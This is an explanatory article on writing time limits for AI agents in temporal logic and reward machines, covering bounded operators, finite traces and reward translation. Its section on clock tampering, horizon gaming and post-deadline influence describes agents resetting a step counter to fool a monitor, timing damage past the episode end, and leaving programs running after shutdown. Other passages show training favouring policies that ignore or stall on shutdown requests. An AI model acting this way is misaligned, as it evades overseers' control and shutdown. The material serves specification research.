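# Specifying time-bounded AI behaviour with temporal logics, and what goes wrong

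## Background: writing a time limit as a formula

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how the truth of statements changes over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), one of the most widely used, adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 to specify what a running program should do, and engineers have since used it to check software and robot controllers. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, researchers have used LTL formulas to replace or supplement the usual numerical reward. For agents built on large language models, a separate program can check the agent's plan or actions against a formula.

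Time limits are a natural use for such formulas. A designer may want an AI system to finish by a deadline, switch off soon after a request, or act only within a fixed period. A formula can state such a limit briefly and exactly, and a machine can check it. But the system's effects may still fall outside the period the designer had in mind, depending largely on what counts as a step and what counts as the end.

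Suppose an agent's task is to write a report and send it to a client, and its designer sets three limits. The agent must deliver the report within 10 steps. If an operator sends a shutdown request, the agent must be off within 3 steps. The agent may act only during an episode, which is one run of the agent from start to finish and lasts 20 steps. To write these limits as formulas, the designer must make several decisions that the English leaves open.

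### States, labels and traces

The standard model of an agent in an uncertain world is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, s₀). S contains the possible states and A the possible actions, and both sets are finite. For each state and action, P gives the probabilities of the possible next states, and every run begins in s₀. In the example, a state might record how much of the report exists, whether a request is pending and whether the agent is running. The actions might be to write, send, wait or switch off. The next state is uncertain because the operator may or may not send a request at any given step.

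A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state, while a non-Markovian policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions. An agent with a time limit may need the history. Suppose it is asked to switch off and uses all the time it is allowed, say to save its draft. It must then distinguish a request that just arrived from one that arrived two steps ago. If the state records only that a request is pending, the agent can work out the request's age only from the history. Yang and colleagues allow non-Markovian policies because the best policy for an LTL formula is, in general, non-Markovian.

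The horizon is the number of steps over which an agent's reward counts. Here it is 20, the same as the length of the episode, but the two can differ. For example, reinforcement learning often uses an infinite horizon, where the objective is an infinite sum of rewards and each later step counts for a little less.

Formulas do not mention states directly. They mention atomic propositions, simple statements that are either true or false at a given step, and a labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. Three propositions are enough for the example:

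- *done*: the report reaches the client at this step;
- *request*: a shutdown request arrives at this step;
- *off*: the agent is not running.

As the agent runs, it passes through a sequence of states, and the labelling function turns this into a sequence of labels called the trace. A formula is true or false of a trace. Because the world involves chance, one policy can produce many traces, so the usual aim is to find the policy most likely to produce a trace that satisfies the formula.

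Someone has to build the labelling function, and its quality limits what any formula can achieve. If *off* is true whenever the agent's main process has exited, it is true both when the agent has stopped completely and when a copy continues on another machine. The two cases give the same trace, so no formula over these three propositions can distinguish them.

### The three limits as formulas

Number the positions of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on. LTL's temporal operators then have these meanings at a position k:

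- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at position k+1.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at position k or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at position k and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at k or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from k up to, but not including, that one.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Yang and colleagues illustrate the operators with well-known control tasks. Keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart is G *up*, getting a car to the top of a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G *up*.

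None of these formulas contains a number. For that one needs a bounded operator, a temporal operator with a time limit. Heim and Dimitrova (2023), in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)*, define a bounded "eventually", here F≤n φ, which is true at position k if φ is true at one of the positions k, k+1, …, k+n. The designer's limits become three rules:

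- the deadline rule, F≤10 *done*;
- the shutdown rule, G(*request* → F≤3 *off*);
- the stay-off rule, G(*off* → G *off*).

The arrow means "implies", and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The shutdown rule is therefore true of any run in which no request arrives, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

The stay-off rule expresses only part of the episode limit. It sets no deadline, so an agent that never switches off satisfies it. The program that runs the agent enforces the deadline outside the formula, by running the agent for positions 0 to 19 and then stopping it. A designer who wants the whole limit in the logic can also require *off* to be true at position 20, which takes twenty X operators in front of *off*. The stay-off rule then keeps *off* true at every later position.

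Heim and Dimitrova use a small example from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a formula, to show why numeric time limits matter. Their specification for the front door of an office building requires the door to be locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and to open eventually if there is a fire. A controller can satisfy these requirements, but if a fire breaks out at night, the one that the synthesis procedure constructs opens the door in the morning. The unbounded shutdown rule G(*request* → F *off*) has the same gap, because an agent can work for another year after the request before switching off and still satisfy the rule.

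Small errors are easy to make at this stage. "Within 10 steps" could mean ten positions or eleven, depending on whether the starting position counts, and F≤10 covers eleven. Larger errors are common when a language model does the translating. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies of specifications and safety checks for language-model agents and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from English into PDDL, a formal planning language, had the right meaning. This is a single benchmark and it did not test LTL, but the same danger exists with LTL. A formula can be well formed, and a checker can confirm that the agent satisfies it, even though it doesn't express what the designer meant.

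### Counting down to the deadline

A bounded operator adds no expressive power to LTL. It abbreviates a formula with nested "next" operators, so that F≤3 *off* stands for

*off* ∨ X(*off* ∨ X(*off* ∨ X *off*)),

where ∨ means "or". Heim and Dimitrova use this equivalence as a procedure that works one step at a time. F≤50 a is equivalent to a ∨ X F≤49 a. If a is true now, the obligation is met. If not, F≤49 a must hold at the next position, and so on down to F≤0 a, where a must be true at once because no steps remain.

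Two traces show how the rules work. In the table, a dash means that none of the three propositions is true.

| Position | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | – | – |
| 3 | *done* | – |
| 4 | – | – |
| 5 | *request* | *request* |
| 6 | – | – |
| 7 | *off* | – |
| 8 | *off* | – |
| 9–10 | *off* | *off* |
| 11 | *off* | *done* |
| 12 onwards | *off* | *off* |

In the good trace, the report arrives at position 3, before position 10, so the deadline rule is true. The only request comes at position 5, where the shutdown rule requires F≤3 *off*. Because *off* is false at position 5, F≤2 *off* must hold at position 6. *off* is also false at position 6, so F≤1 *off* must hold at position 7, which it does because the agent is off by then. The agent stays off from then on, which satisfies the stay-off rule.

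The bad trace breaks all three rules. The countdown from the request reaches F≤0 *off* at position 8 while the agent is still running, so the shutdown rule fails there, and switching off at position 9 is too late. No report arrives by position 10, which breaks the deadline rule. At position 11 the agent comes back on to deliver the report, which breaks the stay-off rule.

Nested formulas become very long when the bounds are large. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms in plain LTL. The length of the nested formula grows with the bound itself, while the length of the bounded formula grows only with the number of digits in the bound (seven for 1,000,000), so the nested formula is exponentially longer. Heim and Dimitrova avoid the expansion with countdown timers. A single timer that starts at 51 and drops by one at every transition replaces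 the 51 formulas from F≤50 a to F≤0 a. A reward machine, a finite automaton that reads labels and outputs rewards, can do the same counting in its states.

### What a bound does to a liveness property

That the bad trace fails at definite positions is a consequence of the bounds. The classic account of why comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property means that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property means that some "good thing" eventually does. Their formal versions turn on what a finite beginning of an execution, a prefix, can settle:

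- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that lies in P.

Mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never execute their critical sections at the same time, is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. Termination is a liveness property because a program that has run for a very long time may still stop.

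The unbounded requirement F *off* is a liveness property, like termination, because even after a million positions without *off*, *off* may still hold at the next one. F≤3 *off* is violated after four positions without *off*, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. The bound has turned a liveness property into a safety property, with the fourth missed position as the "bad thing". The shutdown rule as a whole is also a safety property, and its bad thing is a request followed by too long a wait. Such requirements are usually called bounded liveness because they come from adding a bound to a liveness property. Since they are safety properties, Heim and Dimitrova work in an extension of Safety LTL, a fragment of LTL that contains no unbounded "eventually".

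The conversion removes the liveness requirement entirely. Alpern and Schneider prove that the set of all executions, which no execution can violate, is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a given property P, let Q be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all executions except those that are in Q but not in P. Then L is a liveness property, and the intersection of Q and L is exactly P. For example, *working* U *done* splits into the safety property that the agent does not stop working before the report is done and the liveness property that the report is eventually done. For F≤10 *done*, Q is already the whole rule, so L is the set of all executions.

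This makes a time limit easier to enforce. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, starts from the fact that an observer can detect any violation of a safety property from a finite prefix, but can never do so for a liveness property. A program that watches the agent's trace can therefore raise an alarm at the step where the bounded shutdown rule fails, but would never have grounds to raise one under the unbounded rule.

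### When the clock is part of the system

All of this uses the position number as the clock. Position 8 follows position 7 in every trace, whatever the agent does. Outside such models, most time limits are in seconds, which come from a device or a program variable.

The survey *Timed temporal logics* distinguishes plain temporal logics, which constrain the order of events, from timed ones, which also constrain the delays between them. Metric temporal logic does this by attaching time intervals to its operators. For example, F[0,3] *off* means that the agent is off within 3 units of time, however many steps it takes in that period. This is more realistic, but Heim and Dimitrova note that constructing a controller from a metric temporal formula is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The problem becomes decidable if the designer fixes in advance which clocks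 the controller has and which comparisons it can make with them. Heim and Dimitrova themselves work with discrete steps.

Real-valued time also complicates the claim that a bound produces a safety property. In *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems*, Henzinger (1991) works with sequences of observations, each consisting of a state and a time. He normally requires that the times never decrease (monotonicity) and that they eventually pass every bound (progress, or time divergence). Suppose the agent must be off within 3 seconds of a request but isn't. Because time progresses, some later observation has a time more than 3 seconds after the request, with no *off* in between. Because time never decreases, no *off* after that observation can fall within the 3 seconds. No continuation of the finite prefix up to that observation can satisfy the rule, so the rule is a safety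 property.

The argument needs both progress and monotonicity. Without progress, the clock may stop. In Henzinger's counterexample, the request comes at time 0, every later observation also has time 0, and the required response never comes. This sequence violates the rule, but the violation is not final at any finite point, because the agent could still switch off at the next observation while the clock reads 0. The rule is then no longer a safety property. If monotonicity is dropped too, even a missed deadline can be repaired by a later *off* whose time is before the deadline. Henzinger classifies bounded response without any condition on time as a liveness property, which is what the bound was supposed to avoid.

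Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, generalized this by defining properties as safe or live relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. That condition is harmless for physical time, but less so when the clock is a counter in the same computer as the agent. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, represent time by an ordinary program variable called *now*, and warn that it can stop, or can keep advancing towards a limit that it never reaches (a Zeno run). They also observe that a safety property allows a system to behave properly for a while and then freeze, with every variable keeping its value forever. If *now* is among the frozen variables, the rule "*now* never passes the deadline while the agent is on" remains true.

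### The last step of a finite trace

LTL in its original form describes infinite traces, but a 20-step episode is finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine how the meanings of some operators change when the trace is finite. "Always" means "at every position from now to the last". "Next φ" is false at the last position for any φ, since there is no next position. Some combinations of operators become redundant. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often, and F G φ means that φ eventually becomes true and stays true. On a finite trace, both mean that φ is true at the last position.

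*LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, has two versions of "next". Strong next is false at the last position, as in De Giacomo and Vardi's definition, and weak next is true there.

The choice between strong and weak next can decide whether the agent has obeyed a shutdown request. Suppose an episode consists of positions 0 to 19, a request arrives at position 18, and the agent is still running at positions 18 and 19. With strong next, F≤3 *off* is false at position 18, because the agent was not off at 18 or 19 and there are no later positions. With weak next, the same formula is true, because the trace ends before the three steps are up. Strong next therefore counts a shutdown that the agent had no time to complete as a failure, while weak next cancels any obligation still open when the episode ends. Weak next is risky if the agent has some control over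 when the episode ends.

People rarely make this choice explicitly. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014) say in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* that researchers have wrongly blurred the finite and infinite readings, and suggest this may be because the formulas in use often give the same result under both. The finite reading is natural for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and judge it by the finite-trace semantics.

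On a finite trace with positions 0 to 19, the stay-off rule G(*off* → G *off*) means only that an agent that switches off stays off through position 19. If it starts again at position 25, the rule is still true of the episode. De Giacomo and Vardi's translation from finite to infinite traces makes this limit explicit. They add a proposition *Tail*, which is true while the finite trace lasts and false forever after, and attach it to the temporal operators, so that "always φ" becomes "φ is true whenever *Tail* is true". The translated formula does not constrain the positions in the infinite trace that come after the finite trace ends.

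Alpern and Schneider instead turn a terminating execution into an infinite one by repeating its final state forever. This convention is sensible for a program that produces only a final answer, but for an agent that has sent emails or started other programs, using it means assuming that the world stops changing when the agent stops.

### Which rules a finite prefix can settle

Safety and liveness divide properties by whether a finite prefix can refute them. One can equally ask whether a finite prefix can confirm them. Manna and Pnueli, in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, arrange temporal properties in classes, of which Yang and colleagues use three:

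- A formula is *finitary* if there is a number H such that any two traces with the same first H positions either both satisfy it or both violate it.
- A formula is a *guarantee* formula if there is a set of finite traces such that an infinite trace satisfies the formula exactly when at least one of its prefixes is in the set.
- A formula is a *safety* formula if there is a set of finite traces such that an infinite trace satisfies the formula exactly when all of its prefixes are in the set.

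A formula is finitary exactly when it is both a guarantee formula and a safety formula. The software library Spot has a function that reports a formula's class, and finitary formulas are at the bottom of its list of classes. The classes for the example are as follows.

| Formula | Can a finite prefix confirm it? | Can a finite prefix refute it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| F *done* | yes | no | guarantee |
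| F≤10 *done* | yes | yes | finitary |
| G(*request* → F *off*) | no | no | neither guarantee nor safety |
| G(*request* → F≤3 *off*) | no | yes | safety |
| G(*off* → G *off*) | no | yes | safety |

The deadline rule is finitary. With H = 11, which covers positions 0 to 10, whether a trace satisfies the rule depends only on whether *done* is true at at least one of those positions.

The shutdown rule is not finitary, although it also contains a number, because the "always" in front has no bound. For any H, there are two traces that agree on their first H positions, with no request in those positions, but get different verdicts. In one, no request ever arrives, so the trace satisfies the rule. In the other, a request arrives at the next position and the agent never switches off, so the trace violates the rule. A similar pair of traces shows that the stay-off rule is not finitary either. The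 agent never switches off in one trace, and in the other it switches off after position H and then starts again.

A designer can make the shutdown rule finitary by bounding the "always" as well. G≤19(*request* → F≤3 *off*) covers requests at positions 0 to 19. A request at position 19 gives the agent until position 22 to shut down, so H = 23 is enough. The agent may ignore a request at position 20 or later without violating the rule. This makes no difference if the system really has stopped by then, but if it is still running somewhere, the rule no longer requires it to shut down when asked.

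### Clock tampering, horizon gaming and post-deadline influence

An agent can satisfy a time limit as written and still defeat its purpose, and there are three main ways in which this happens.

Clock tampering is meeting a time limit by changing, stopping or misreporting the clock that measures it. For example, an agent may be required to stop within 3 steps of a shutdown request, while a file that the agent can edit stores the step count. The agent can keep working by repeatedly resetting the count to zero, and a monitor that reads the file will never detect that the limit was exceeded.

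Horizon gaming means raising one's score by exploiting or changing when an episode ends. The reporting agent might delay a risky shortcut until position 19, so that the damage occurs after the last step that counts. Or it might end the episode as soon as a request arrives, so that weak next cancels the obligation.

Post-deadline influence means the effects of an agent's actions that continue after the period its specification covers. For example, at position 15 the agent might schedule a program that keeps writing to the client for months. The agent itself is off from position 20 onward, and all three rules are still true.

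## Reward machines and timed reward machines

A formula is true or false of a whole trace, but a reinforcement learning agent learns from a numerical reward after each step. To train an agent on a time limit, a designer has to turn the formula into rewards. The standard method is to translate the formula into an automaton, run the automaton alongside the MDP, and train the agent on the two together. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) relies on the known result that every formula of LTL on finite traces compiles into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads one label at a time and always has exactly one next state.

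An automaton of this kind only accepts or rejects, while a reward machine also attaches rewards to its transitions. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a common format into which designers can translate LTL and other formal languages.

### A machine for "deliver, then be off"

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine by a finite set of states U, an initial state u₀, a set F of terminal states, and two functions. The first takes the current machine state and the current label and gives the next machine state. The second gives the reward, which in the simple version of the definition is a number that depends only on the machine state and the label.

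Take the agent that must deliver a report and then switch off. Without a time limit, the machine needs two states besides the terminal ones:

- *Working* is the initial state. A label with *done* moves the machine to *delivered*. If the agent switches off first, the machine moves to the terminal state *failure*.
- From *delivered*, a label with *off* moves the machine to the terminal state *success*, with a reward of 1. All other transitions give 0.

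Switching off earns 1 after the agent delivers the report and 0 before, so the reward depends on the past. But an agent that delivers the report at position 5,000 also earns 1. Discounting gives the agent some incentive to deliver sooner, because a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.9. This reduces the value of late delivery but sets no deadline.

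Suppose the report must arrive by position 10 and the agent must be off within 3 steps of delivery. The machine has no clock, so it has to count steps using its states. It starts at position 0 and reads its first label at position 1. Assume the report never arrives while the agent is off.

| Machine state | Next state if *done* | Next state if *off* | Next state if neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ to w₈ (working) | d₀ | failure | the next w |
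| w₉ (last chance to deliver) | d₀ | failure | failure |
| d₀, d₁ (delivered) | the next d | success, reward 1 | the next d |
| d₂ (last chance to switch off) | failure | success, reward 1 | failure |

The machine has grown from 2 states to 13, not counting the terminal ones, and a cleverer design would not avoid this growth. If one run has gone 4 steps without a delivery and another has gone 7, and the report arrives 6 steps later in both, only the first run meets the deadline. A machine that was in the same state after both histories would give both runs the same result, which would be wrong for one of them. The same argument applies to any two counts below 10, so a deadline of N steps requires at least N states. A reward machine cannot count without an upper limit, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, because its set of states is finite.

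If the environment state already contains a step counter, the labelling function can read it and output a proposition *late*, so the machine again needs only a few states. But the time limit then depends on a counter that the agent may be able to change.

### Q-learning on the product

The agent needs to observe the machine state as well as the environment state, since the right action may depend on both. The product of an MDP and a reward machine therefore has states (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. When the agent takes action a in (s, u), the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability P(s′ | s, a), and the machine moves to the state that its transition function gives for u and the new label. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the product is an ordinary MDP, in which the reward depends only on the current step. Any reinforcement learning algorithm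 can therefore run on it.

Q-learning, the simplest such algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate q(s, u, a) for each pair and action. The estimate stands for the discounted sum of rewards that the agent will collect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step with reward r, the algorithm moves the estimate some way towards

r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. If the machine has reached a terminal state, the target is just r.

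Suppose γ is 0.9, every action has a certain outcome, and the agent has a finished draft that it can either send or polish for another step. Switching off in d₀ earns 1, so its estimate becomes 1. Sending the draft earns nothing but leads to d₀, so its estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In w₄, polishing first and sending next is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In w₉, polishing is worth 0 because it leads to failure. The draft is the same in both cases, so the agent can tell only from the machine state that its time has run out.

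The agent needs a larger table, since it must learn separate estimates for every count. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the extra experience this requires by using counterfactual experiences. After each real step from s to s′, the algorithm computes what the machine would have done from each of its states and updates the corresponding estimates. One attempt at sending the draft then teaches the agent about sending it at every count from w₀ to w₉. Tabular Q-learning with this addition still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

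In the product, every reward after a terminal state is zero, so the agent's effects after the deadline, such as emails from a program it scheduled, do not change its return. The machine also stops checking whether the agent stays off.

### When the translation rewards the wrong policy

The shutdown rule G(*request* → F≤3 *off*) applies to infinite traces, for which the translation is harder to get right. An automaton for infinite traces accepts or rejects according to which transitions keep recurring. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if some accepting transition occurs infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions, and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, transitions in B occur only finitely often and some transition in G occurs infinitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula, but deterministic Büchi automata can express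 only some of them.

This made Rabin automata the natural first choice. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes how Sadigh and colleagues built a reward function from each Rabin pair in 2014, rewarding transitions in G and penalizing those in B. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximizes the reward also does so, given a suitable discount factor and a large enough penalty.

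Hahn and colleagues refute this with a grid of four cells. In each cell the agent can rest, which keeps it where it is, or go, which moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The agent starts in one corner. Its row neighbour has the label g₀, its column neighbour has the label g₁, and the diagonally opposite cell is forbidden. The formula is

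(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and b marks the forbidden cell. The agent must eventually stay in one of the two good cells for ever, and must never enter the forbidden one. This is easy: go once, then rest. It succeeds with probability 1.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each good cell, and the designer must choose one pair before training. Suppose the designer chooses the pair for g₀. If the first move takes the agent to g₁, resting there earns no positive reward, so the agent moves again. With probability p it enters the forbidden cell, and with probability 1 − p it returns to the start. Its chance x of ever reaching g₀ satisfies x = p + (1 − p)²x, so x = 1/(2 − p). For the other pair, the same reasoning gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both are 2/3. The agent that maximizes its reward therefore violates the formula a third of the time, although a simple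 policy exists that never violates it.

A second counterexample arises even when there are no pairs to choose between. Büchi acceptance requires accepting transitions to recur for ever, however rarely, but rewarding each one makes their frequency matter. If each earns a reward of 1, a policy that is certain to produce one every ten steps averages 0.1 per step. A policy with a 0.5 probability of producing one at every step, and a 0.5 probability of never producing any, has an expected average of 0.5. An agent that maximises average reward therefore chooses the second policy, although it violates the specification with probability 0.5.

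Discounting can produce a similar error with the shutdown rule. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at which it has not yet broken the rule, with γ = 0.99. Policy A is certain to break the rule after 1,000 steps. Policy B breaks it immediately with probability 0.1, and otherwise never. The expected return is almost 100 for A and 90 for B, so training selects the policy that is certain to ignore a shutdown request eventually.

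Hahn and colleagues repair the translation in two steps. They first replace the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has an initial part and a final part. The final part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and cannot be left once entered. The jump from the initial part to the final part is a choice, which becomes an extra action for the agent in the product. In the grid, the agent can first see which good cell it has reached and then commit to staying there, so the designer no longer has to choose in advance.

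In their second step, Hahn and colleagues change the reward by adding an absorbing state t to the product and making it the agent's objective to reach t. At each accepting transition, the run moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues normally, where 0 < ζ < 1. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, however rare they are, while a run with only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is small when ζ is close enough to 1. They prove that for every ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximizes the chance of reaching t also maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula.

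The threshold depends on the environment. With ζ = 0.99, policy A still looks better than policy B, because 1,000 accepting transitions are almost certain to include a move to t. With ζ = 0.999, A reaches t with probability 0.63 and B with probability 0.9, so B correctly ranks higher. A designer who does not know the environment cannot work out the threshold, which is one reason Yang and colleagues find limits on what an agent can learn from LTL formulas.

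Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models, including both counterexamples, and a model checker with full access to each model confirmed the probabilities that Q-learning had found. In one model, the agent chooses between a chain with accepting transitions all the way to a dead end and a chain whose accepting transitions come only at the end but then continue for ever. In theory, any ζ gives the right answer, because the second chain satisfies the formula with probability 1. But with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally, and its policy mixed them, satisfying the formula with probability 0.5. The probability rose to 1 only when ζ was close to 1.

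*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) confirms that the direct Rabin translation fails. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata remain in use in 2026, for example in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026). The deadline rule avoids the problem because it is finitary. A finite automaton can decide by position 10 whether the rule has been met, so the reward can be 1 or 0.

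### Clocks, guards and resets

A machine that counts one-second steps towards a one-hour deadline needs 3,600 states. Timed automata can describe the deadline more compactly. In *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Topcu (2019) translated formulas with time windows into timed automata and ran Q-learning on the environment state, automaton state and clock value together. In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to reward machines.

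A timed reward machine has a finite set of clocks, which all start at 0 and advance together. Each transition has a guard, which compares clocks with whole numbers (for example x ≤ 10), and a list of clocks that it resets to 0. The machine takes a transition only if the label matches and the guard is true. Roy and colleagues consider only deterministic machines, in which two transitions from the same state with the same label never have guards that are true at the same time.

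"Deliver, then be off" now needs one clock x and the original two states. In *working*, a label containing *done* moves the machine to *delivered* and resets x if x ≤ 10. In *delivered*, a label containing *off* moves it to *success* with a reward of 1 if x ≤ 3. If x exceeds the limit in either state, the machine moves to *failure*.

The shorter description does not make the agent's task smaller. The product must include the clock value, because the agent has to know how much time is left. Roy and colleagues keep the product finite by treating all clock values above the largest constant in the guards as the same. Here that leaves the values 0 to 10 and "more than 10", so each environment state has 2 × 12 = 24 combinations of machine state and clock value, compared with 13 for the counting machine.

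Clocks add control over timing. In a timed reward machine, the agent chooses a pair (d, a), meaning that it waits d units of time and then takes action a, which takes 1 unit. All clocks advance by d + 1. The delay d is a whole number under the digital semantics and can be any non-negative real number under the real-time semantics. The machine can attach rewards to transitions and to time spent waiting, and a negative reward for waiting acts as a penalty.

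Discounting follows the elapsed time and not the number of decisions. If the agent makes decision i at time tᵢ and then waits for dᵢ, its total return is

G = Σ γ^tᵢ · (transition reward + waiting reward), with tᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ + dᵢ + 1.

With digital time and a waiting reward of c per unit, the waiting term is c(1 + γ + … + γ^(dᵢ−1)). With real time, an integral replaces the sum.

Roy and colleagues illustrate this with two trajectories through the same four states, s₀ to s₃. The agent receives a reward of 5 for reaching s₁ and 10 for reaching s₃. It loses 2 per unit of time spent waiting in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. In both trajectories, the agent first waits 2 units in s₀. It then waits 1 unit in s₁ in the first trajectory, and 1 unit in s₂ in the second. With γ = 0.9 and digital time, the returns are as follows.

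| Decision | Waits in s₁ | Waits in s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave s₀ | 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) = 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Leave s₁ (time 3) | 0.9³ × (−1) = −0.73 | 0 |
| Leave s₂ (time 5 or 4) | 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 | 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) = 3.94 |
| Return | about 6.4 | about 5.1 |

Both trajectories take the same actions and reach s₃ at time 6, and a machine without clocks or waiting costs would not distinguish them. The trajectories rank in the same order under real time, with returns of 6.61 and 5.46.

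In the table, the reward of 10 is discounted by 0.9⁵ in one case and 0.9⁴ in the other, although the agent reaches s₃ at the same time in both, because the discount is set when the agent makes its decision, before it waits. Waiting just before a rewarded action therefore does not discount that reward further, and if waiting carried no penalty, the agent would have no reason to take its last action early. A designer who wants the agent to act promptly has to penalise waiting or add a guard.

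Waiting also lets an agent postpone losses. Suppose the agent expects to lose 10 at its next decision. The loss counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 now if the agent doesn't wait, but only 0.9¹¹ × 10, or about 3.1, if it first waits for 10 units. Roy and colleagues prove that waits longer than the largest constant in the guards never help, but they assume that waiting always carries a penalty and that the expected return from each later decision is positive. An agent that can expect only penalties after a shutdown request doesn't meet the second condition, and stalling may be its best policy.

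### Why agents act at the edges of time windows

With digital time, the product has finitely many states and actions, so an optimal policy exists and Q-learning converges to it under the usual conditions. Roy and colleagues prove that an optimal policy may not exist with real time.

In their example, the agent waits for d time units and then makes two moves. Waiting costs 1 per unit. The first move earns 5 if d is greater than 0 and loses 10 otherwise. The second earns 7 if d is less than 1 and loses 10 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the return is −3.7 for d = 0 and −4.1 for d = 1, so an agent with a digital clock always gets a negative return. Between these values the return is positive and rises as d shrinks, from 10.49 for d = 0.5 to 11.13 for d = 0.1 and 11.28 for d = 0.01. It approaches 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3 but never reaches it, because at d = 0 the first move loses 10. There is therefore no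 optimal wait, and an algorithm can at best find a policy whose return is within some small ε of 11.3.

The best waits are near the edge of the window for a general reason. Guards compare clocks only with whole numbers, so no guard on a clock changes its truth value while that clock is strictly between two whole numbers. Within such an interval, if the discount factor is close to 1, the return is almost a linear function of the times at which the agent acts, and a linear function on an interval is greatest at one of the ends. Roy and colleagues therefore make learning practical with a corner-point abstraction, which considers only waits that bring the clocks very close to whole numbers, on one side or the other. They prove that Q-learning on this abstraction finds a policy within ε of the upper limit for a discount factor close enough to 1. Dividing each unit of time into equal parts is simpler,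 but the product grows with every increase in precision.

A designer can therefore expect the agent to act close to its time limit. If an agent has 3 seconds to switch off and earns any reward by running longer, training will favour a policy that switches it off at 2.99 seconds. A lag of 0.02 seconds between the command and the actual stop would then break the limit. Training with a guard of 2.5 seconds would leave room for this lag.

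### The Taxi and Frozen Lake experiments

Roy and colleagues tested their algorithms in two standard small environments. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, in some tasks passing through a green location on the way. In Frozen Lake, it must reach three goals in order without falling into any of ten holes, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. The timed reward machines added minimum waits and deadlines to these tasks. Each experiment lasted at most 300,000 steps, and the results are averages over 10 independent runs.

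| Time | Environment and machine | Product states | Explored states | Learning time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Taxi, machine 1 | 51,000 | 1,050 | 184 |
| Digital | Taxi, machine 3 | 127,500 | 910 | 50 |
| Digital | Frozen Lake, machine 2 | 13,056 | 1,693 | 40 |
| Digital | Frozen Lake, machine 4 | 768 | 174 | 35 |
| Real | Taxi, machine 1 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 | 356 |
| Real | Taxi, machine 3 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 | 84 |
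| Real | Frozen Lake, machine 2 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 | 85 |
| Real | Frozen Lake, machine 4 | 2,880 | 247 | 45 |

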